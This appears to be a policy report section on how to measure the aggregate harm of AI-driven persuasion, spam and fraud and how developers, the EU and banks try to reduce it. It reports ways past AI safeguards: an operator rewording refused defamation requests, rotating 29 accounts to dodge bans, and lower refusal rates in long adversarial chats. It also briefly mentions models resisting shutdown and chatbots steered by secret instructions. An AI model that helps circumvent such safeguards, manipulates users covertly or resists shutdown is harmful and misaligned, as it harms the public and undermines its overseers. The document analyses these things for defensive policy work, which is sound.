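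Kapoor and colleagues warn that when many products depend on one AI model, they may all fail together. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put a vast number of computers at risk because they used similar processors. Open models could reduce the danger, since firms can adapt them in different ways. But no one can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas the owner of a shared chatbot can correct it for everyone at once. xAI's most blatant changes to Grok lasted only hours or days. An estimate of harm from a shared cause should therefore include how long the cause lasts as well as how many users it affects.

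### Can tiny harms add up to a grave one?

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit argues that each torturer still acts as wrongly as before.

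Parfit uses a case about thirst to answer the objection that a pain can't have become worse if the person couldn't notice the change. A thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart, and a thousand wounded men will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose that, once the men have a tenth of a pint each, none of them can notice another thousandth. If an unnoticeable change can't relieve thirst, then none of the next 900 additions relieves it, and a man who drinks a whole pint is as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth. That is absurd, so either people can benefit without noticing, or many acts can together do something that none of them does alone. In both cases, it is wrong to ignore an effect just because nobody notices it.

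Parfit preferred to explain the torturers' guilt by what they do together, since some people doubt that one torturer acting alone would do wrong. A few years later, in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he no longer thought that morality ever needs to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. The two positions differ on why each act is wrong, but an assessor can count the suffering without choosing between them.

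When messages are cheap to send, a single sender may do a small harm to each of many people. Parfit describes a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. A spammer who takes two seconds from each of 100 million people uses up about 55,600 hours, or almost 28 years of full-time work. In other cases, the harm comes from many people who each do very little. One job applicant who uses AI to write a cover letter barely reduces what employers can learn from such letters, but millions of applicants doing so reduce it a lot. That loss belongs in the total even if none of the applicants did anything wrong.

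Small risks are easier to add than small harms, because a small risk to many people becomes a large harm to a few of them. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used this to argue for health measures that slightly reduce everyone's risk. In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) gives the example of a disease that kills 2 in 10 million people. Reducing the risk by 1 in 10 million would mean almost nothing to any individual, but in a population of 300 million it would prevent 30 deaths. John explains in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that such measures can improve a population's health more than helping only the people at highest risk.

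The same can be true of fraud. Suppose 1 million adults in a country each have a 5% chance of losing money to a scam in a given year, and the other 49 million each have a 0.5% chance. The high-risk group would have about 50,000 victims and everyone else about 245,000. Halving the risk for the high-risk group would prevent about 25,000 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a tenth would prevent about 29,500.

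But fraud losses, unlike deaths, vary greatly in severity. If the high-risk victims lose $10,000 each and the others lose $500, protecting the high-risk group prevents $250 million in losses, while protecting everyone slightly prevents about $62 million. The better policy therefore depends on whether the assessor counts victims or dollars lost.

### Objections to simple adding

If harms simply add up, then some number of mild headaches must be worse than one death. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. Kelleher describes an alternative that compares people's claims to be helped one at a time. A person whose life is in danger has a stronger claim than any single person with a headache, so saving the life comes first however many people have headaches.

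The objection applies to spam as well. If an hour is worth $20, the 55,600 hours the spammer wastes are worth about $1.1 million. If we simply add up losses, that is as bad as 28 people each losing $40,000, the average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI. But hardly any recipient would miss two seconds, while some of the 28 might lose their life savings.

Comparing individuals one at a time can mislead too. Kelleher discusses a thought experiment by the ethicist Tony Hope in which rescuers try to save a trapped miner. The more rescuers there are, the safer each one is.

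| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

In Hope's example of a mine rescue, every rescuer would prefer the largest party, but about ten of its members would die to save one miner. Hope uses the example to argue that health services shouldn't neglect prevention just because it helps each person only slightly. Kelleher objects that the rescuers take on a new risk, while a health service that doesn't pay for prevention leaves people with a risk they already had. This objection has less force when Hope's argument is applied to AI fraud, because the fraudster creates the risk.

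People disagree about whether the distribution of risk matters when the expected number of deaths is the same. The philosopher Norman Daniels imagines five tablets that could either save Alice, who will otherwise die, or protect five people who each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying. One expected life is at stake either way, and Daniels would save Alice. Kelleher argues that small individual risks don't weaken the case for prevention. An assessor can serve readers on both sides by reporting the total harm and how many people suffered a severe loss.

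In Parfit's example of the torturers, more pain is always worse for the victims, but someone who changes their mind may have moved closer to the truth. An assessor therefore has to say what was wrong with the change, or with the way it came about, before counting a million changed answers as a million harms.

### Harms without a price

El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm from AI persuasion. Economic harm can be measured in money, but there is no obvious unit for psychological, political or privacy harm, or for the loss of autonomy. The researchers treat manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong.

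The total is larger if we count the people wronged instead of the answers changed. In the example with 100 million users, the hidden arguments changed about a million answers. But 60% of users in the experiment met those arguments, and at that rate 60 million people would meet them. If giving people a chatbot with secret instructions to change their minds also wrongs them, even when the subject never comes up, the total is 100 million.

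It is more informative to report how many people someone tried to manipulate with a chatbot, by what means and for how long, than to ask users how much they would pay to avoid the chatbot. Richer people can pay more, so a measure based on payment would count their autonomy for more than that of poorer people. Readers can judge from the reported facts how serious the manipulation is.

Even when harm is financial, adding up the dollars lost can misstate it, because a $5,000 loss counts the same whoever bears it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, that loss is about 11 times as bad for someone with $20,000 as for someone with $200,000.

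Some harms belong to a society as a whole. One that concerns Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is damage to a society's capacity to form shared judgements and act on them through accountable institutions. Testing each AI output separately would miss this damage, because every AI-written comment to a public body might be acceptable on its own. An assessor could instead track how long people wait for a decision, what share of valid complaints gets an inquiry, and whether those figures worsen most for people without lawyers or lobbyists. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that public institutions tended to favour organised and well-funded groups before AI.

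The harm from lost trust can also be counted twice. If people distrust their email and pay for a filter, the price of the filter already covers part of that harm. Only the worry and missed messages that remain should be added separately.

### A procedure for an assessor

1. Name the sender, the audience, the period and the outcome, such as votes, dollars or hours.
2. Multiply the effect by the number of people it applies to. Give the range as well as the best estimate, and reduce it for fading up to the date that matters.
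3. Estimate the same outcome without AI, allowing senders and defenders to adapt in both cases, and subtract it.
4. If the harm depends on a vote or another threshold, multiply by the chance that the result is close enough to change.
5. Look for a single cause that could affect everyone at once, and describe a very bad year as well as an average one.
6. Add up only harms of the same kind. Show how many people lost a little, how many lost a lot and which groups they belong to.
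7. Report manipulation, lost trust and overloaded institutions in their own units, and list the benefits and who receives them.
8. State which assumption would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong.

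## How do developers and governments assess and reduce this harm?

AI developers mostly look for harmful persuasion after they release a model, by monitoring how customers use it. Google DeepMind has set a level of manipulative ability that would trigger extra safeguards, but calls it exploratory. Governments favour labels on AI-written messages, among other measures, but labels hardly change what readers believe. Britain's rule that banks must refund scam victims has returned more money to victims but hasn't clearly reduced the amount criminals steal.

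### What the developers' frameworks measure

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers only capabilities that could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria but doesn't explain which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions.

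Persuasion can probably be measured well enough to meet the criteria, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in thousands of conversations, but the harm may be too small. Even if AI had caused all $20.9 billion of the internet crime losses that Americans reported in 2025, the total would be far below hundreds of billions. Only the highest estimates of unreported fraud come close. The last criterion is harder to judge, because most shifts in opinion fade within a year, but an election result lasts for years.

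OpenAI still has to address manipulation under newer laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better defence than testing beforehand.

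The same document defines systemic risk to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A million separate scams that each took $1,000 would cause $1 billion in losses, but no single incident would come close to that amount.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. When a model reaches an earlier alert level, staff assess how close it is to the threshold and prepare a response. The company will release a model that has crossed the threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, normally with a written safety case.

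Google DeepMind's tests use human participants, a representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to one of two AI conditions, only one of which involves explicit steering. They then measure attitudes and behaviour again. The company tracks both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Tracking both matters because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tries doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

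Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. A separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation and evaluates models' capabilities in tiers (Anthropic, 2026).

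### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply, although the code warns that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

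Audience size is therefore part of the definition. The code also lists the number of users, along with a model's capabilities and tendencies, as sources of risk that developers should consider. But developers set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must reduce any risk they find unacceptable before releasing the model. Meta declined to sign the code, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

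Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so it could in principle apply to small losses spread over many people.

| Framework | What it measures | What triggers action | Does audience size count? |
|---|---|---|---|
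| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Nothing on persuasion since April 2025 | No threshold | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Misuse after release | Signs of misuse | Only through what monitoring finds |
| Google DeepMind | Changes in belief and behaviour, and how often a model manipulates | An alert level, then a threshold | Yes, once a model has crossed the threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing on persuasion | No threshold | No |
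| Anthropic, compliance framework | Models' capabilities, in tiers | A model's tier | The tiers rate capabilities |
| European Commission, code of practice | Capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use | Risk that the developer finds unacceptable | Yes |

A test of ability alone gives the same result for a chatbot with 10,000 users as for one with 100 million. A model that shifted support by only 1 point would probably not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, however many users it had, so the company would not go on to consider the scope of the release.

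### Usage policy or severe risk?

The case for handling persuasion through usage policy is that the harm depends mainly on who uses a model and how many people they reach. Developers can't learn either from a test before release, but by monitoring use they can catch a customer running a thousand fake accounts. A limit on persuasive ability could also block useful models, because people can use the same ability to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk others out of one. Field evidence supports relying on usage policy for now, since campaigns still struggle to get people into conversations with AI.

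Critics want persuasion treated as a severe risk because monitoring may come too late. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped the category instead of keeping it as a subject for research. OpenAI's old "critical" level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A developer would want to know before release if its model came close to that. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or as part of its existing policies.

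Usage policies have two further weaknesses. A developer can't monitor an open model once people have downloaded it. And a usage policy restricts customers but not the company, which can change what its chatbot tells all users, as xAI did with Grok. A threshold wouldn't stop a company from slanting its own chatbot either, but outside checks on the chatbot's standing instructions might.

A developer could combine the two approaches by monitoring misuse and also measuring how far each new model shifts opinions, then multiplying that effect by the number of people likely to use the model. Measuring before release matters most if persuasive ability might jump suddenly. If it improves gradually and attention remains scarce, monitoring should catch more of the harm.

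The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts, concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. The later experiments in which AI outperformed champion debaters suggest that AI can be more persuasive than this. The report also found real cases of AI manipulation but no widespread use, and warned that use could grow as models improve. Its finding that use was not widespread still fits the evidence from the midterms.

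### Refusals and account bans

A developer can make harmful messages more expensive to produce by training its models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of two models on 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything political would pass the test on harmful requests but be useless to honest campaigners.

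The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations. Opus responded appropriately in 94% of cases and Sonnet in 90%. An operator with a 6% chance of success at each of ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards, its latest models refused almost every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more capable Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged the models would still need substantial human direction. Safeguards therefore restrict an ability the models already have, and campaign operators can look for another model that refuses less.

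Operators can also reword a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X to influence politics in Malaysia. When Claude recognised one document as political defamation, the operator negotiated blander wording and kept building. Anthropic banned the account and rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale.

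Bans are cheap to get around. A single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories. Replacing all 29 would cost about $200, based on Musser's estimate of $6.84 for each lost account. Anthropic expects the operator to return and has built tools to recognise the same behaviour. Investigations are probably more useful for the evidence they provide to other companies than for the bans they lead to. Anthropic, for example, shared details of the network with the platforms that carried its videos.

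Restrictions can also affect legitimate campaigns. OpenAI bans political adverts on its platform and doesn't let customers create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Campaigns may still use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. The messaging ban covers honest messages as well as deceptive ones, and a small campaign that can't afford writers loses more from it than a rich one that can.

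### Limits on accounts, forwarding and calls

Making fake accounts more expensive should limit exposure even when the text is free. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average was about $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face stricter identity checks. At those prices, verifying 1,000 accounts costs about $260 with American numbers and $4,930 with Japanese ones, while GPT-6 Luna could write and check 10,000 posts for $3.

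An operator can buy phone numbers from whichever country is cheapest, unless platforms restrict accounts that use a number from one country to post about another. Strict identity checks also exclude people without documents and put dissidents at risk if a government obtains the records.

Platforms can also slow the spread of messages. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at once if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported a 70% fall in such forwards. The limit doesn't require anyone to judge what is true, but it slows accurate health advice as much as rumours.

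Phone companies have had less success against bulk calls. American carriers have had to authenticate caller IDs since 2021, with exceptions for some smaller companies and older networks. YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimates that Americans received just over 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and almost 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders, and calls might have increased faster without the rule. But a dishonest caller can still pass authentication, which checks only whether the caller is allowed to use the number.

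### Labels, proof of origin and political adverts

Labels on AI-generated messages are meant to make people more careful about what they believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

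The messages shifted support by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far their views changed, how accurate they found the message or whether they meant to share it. This fits the election experiments, where AI persuaded people who knew they were talking to it.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it and less willing to share it, even when it was true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI would therefore lose some credibility, while a covert operation would avoid that loss by not labeling its content.

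Proof of origin is more useful for pictures and video. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to its images, designed to survive screenshots, and attaches signed data about where each image came from. It has also previewed a public tool for checking images, and acknowledges that none of this is a complete solution. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because a forger can use another company's model. Signed data can help a photographer show where a picture came from, if the camera records it and platforms keep it.

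Disclosure in political advertising has a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, a 2024 study from New York University, found that a notice about AI lowered people's opinion of the candidate who made the advert. That gives campaigns a reason to avoid disclosure, and most AI campaign videos in the 2026 midterms carried no notice. A notice might still deter some campaigns from using AI deceptively, but it also penalises those that use AI for harmless editing.

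Since October 2025, the EU has required political adverts to disclose who paid for them, how much they cost and whether they target particular groups. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political adverts in the EU. This removed an expensive but legal way to reach voters, while operators of fake accounts could carry on as before. New parties probably lose most, because they have fewer followers to reach without paying.

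### Delaying and refunding payments

Defenders can also stop fraud at the payment stage, because the criminal still has to collect the money. Payment checks work whether the message came from a person or an AI model, including an open one. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before.

Delays also affect honest customers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's checks catch half of the frauds and wrongly delay one honest payment in 1,000. The bank would delay about 20 honest payments for every fraud it stopped. That may be reasonable for a large transfer to a new recipient, but not for someone who has to pay a deposit that day.

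In the same month, Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Before that, banks could choose whether to join a refund scheme. The sending and receiving banks now each pay half, which gives receiving banks a reason to close accounts that criminals use to move stolen money.

The rule has helped victims. Banks returned 62% of losses from these scams in 2023, according to the trade body UK Finance. The Payment Systems Regulator found that banks returned 88% of the money covered by the new rule in its first nine months. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out losses that the rule doesn't cover.

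| Scams in which victims sent the money themselves | Losses | Change from a year earlier | Change in number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £450.7 million | −2% | −20% |
| First half of 2025 | £257.5 million | +12% | −8% |

UK Finance's figures show fewer cases but no lasting fall in losses. The rule covered only the last 12 weeks of 2024, so it can't explain most of that year's drop in cases. Losses then rose in the first half of 2025, when the rule applied throughout. They might have risen further without it, but there is no comparison group to test this.

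A refund also doesn't remove the loss from society's total. If a bank repays a victim £10,000, the criminal still has the money, and the bank may recover its costs from customers. Society gains when banks block more scams, or when spreading the loss saves someone from ruin. Some economists worry that customers will take less care if they expect a refund. However, banks may refuse claims from grossly negligent customers, unless they were vulnerable.

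Australia's losses fell further without such a rule. Reported scam losses dropped by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, according to the country's National Anti-Scam Centre, which shares information between banks, phone companies and police. The fall may also have other causes, but it suggests that stopping payments and closing criminals' accounts does more to reduce total losses than deciding who pays afterwards.

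Criminals can avoid these checks by using cryptocurrency. Britain's refund rule doesn't apply when victims send money to their own cryptocurrency account and pass it on from there. A bank can still question the first transfer, but many people buy cryptocurrency legitimately, and a victim who trusts the scammer may insist on going ahead.
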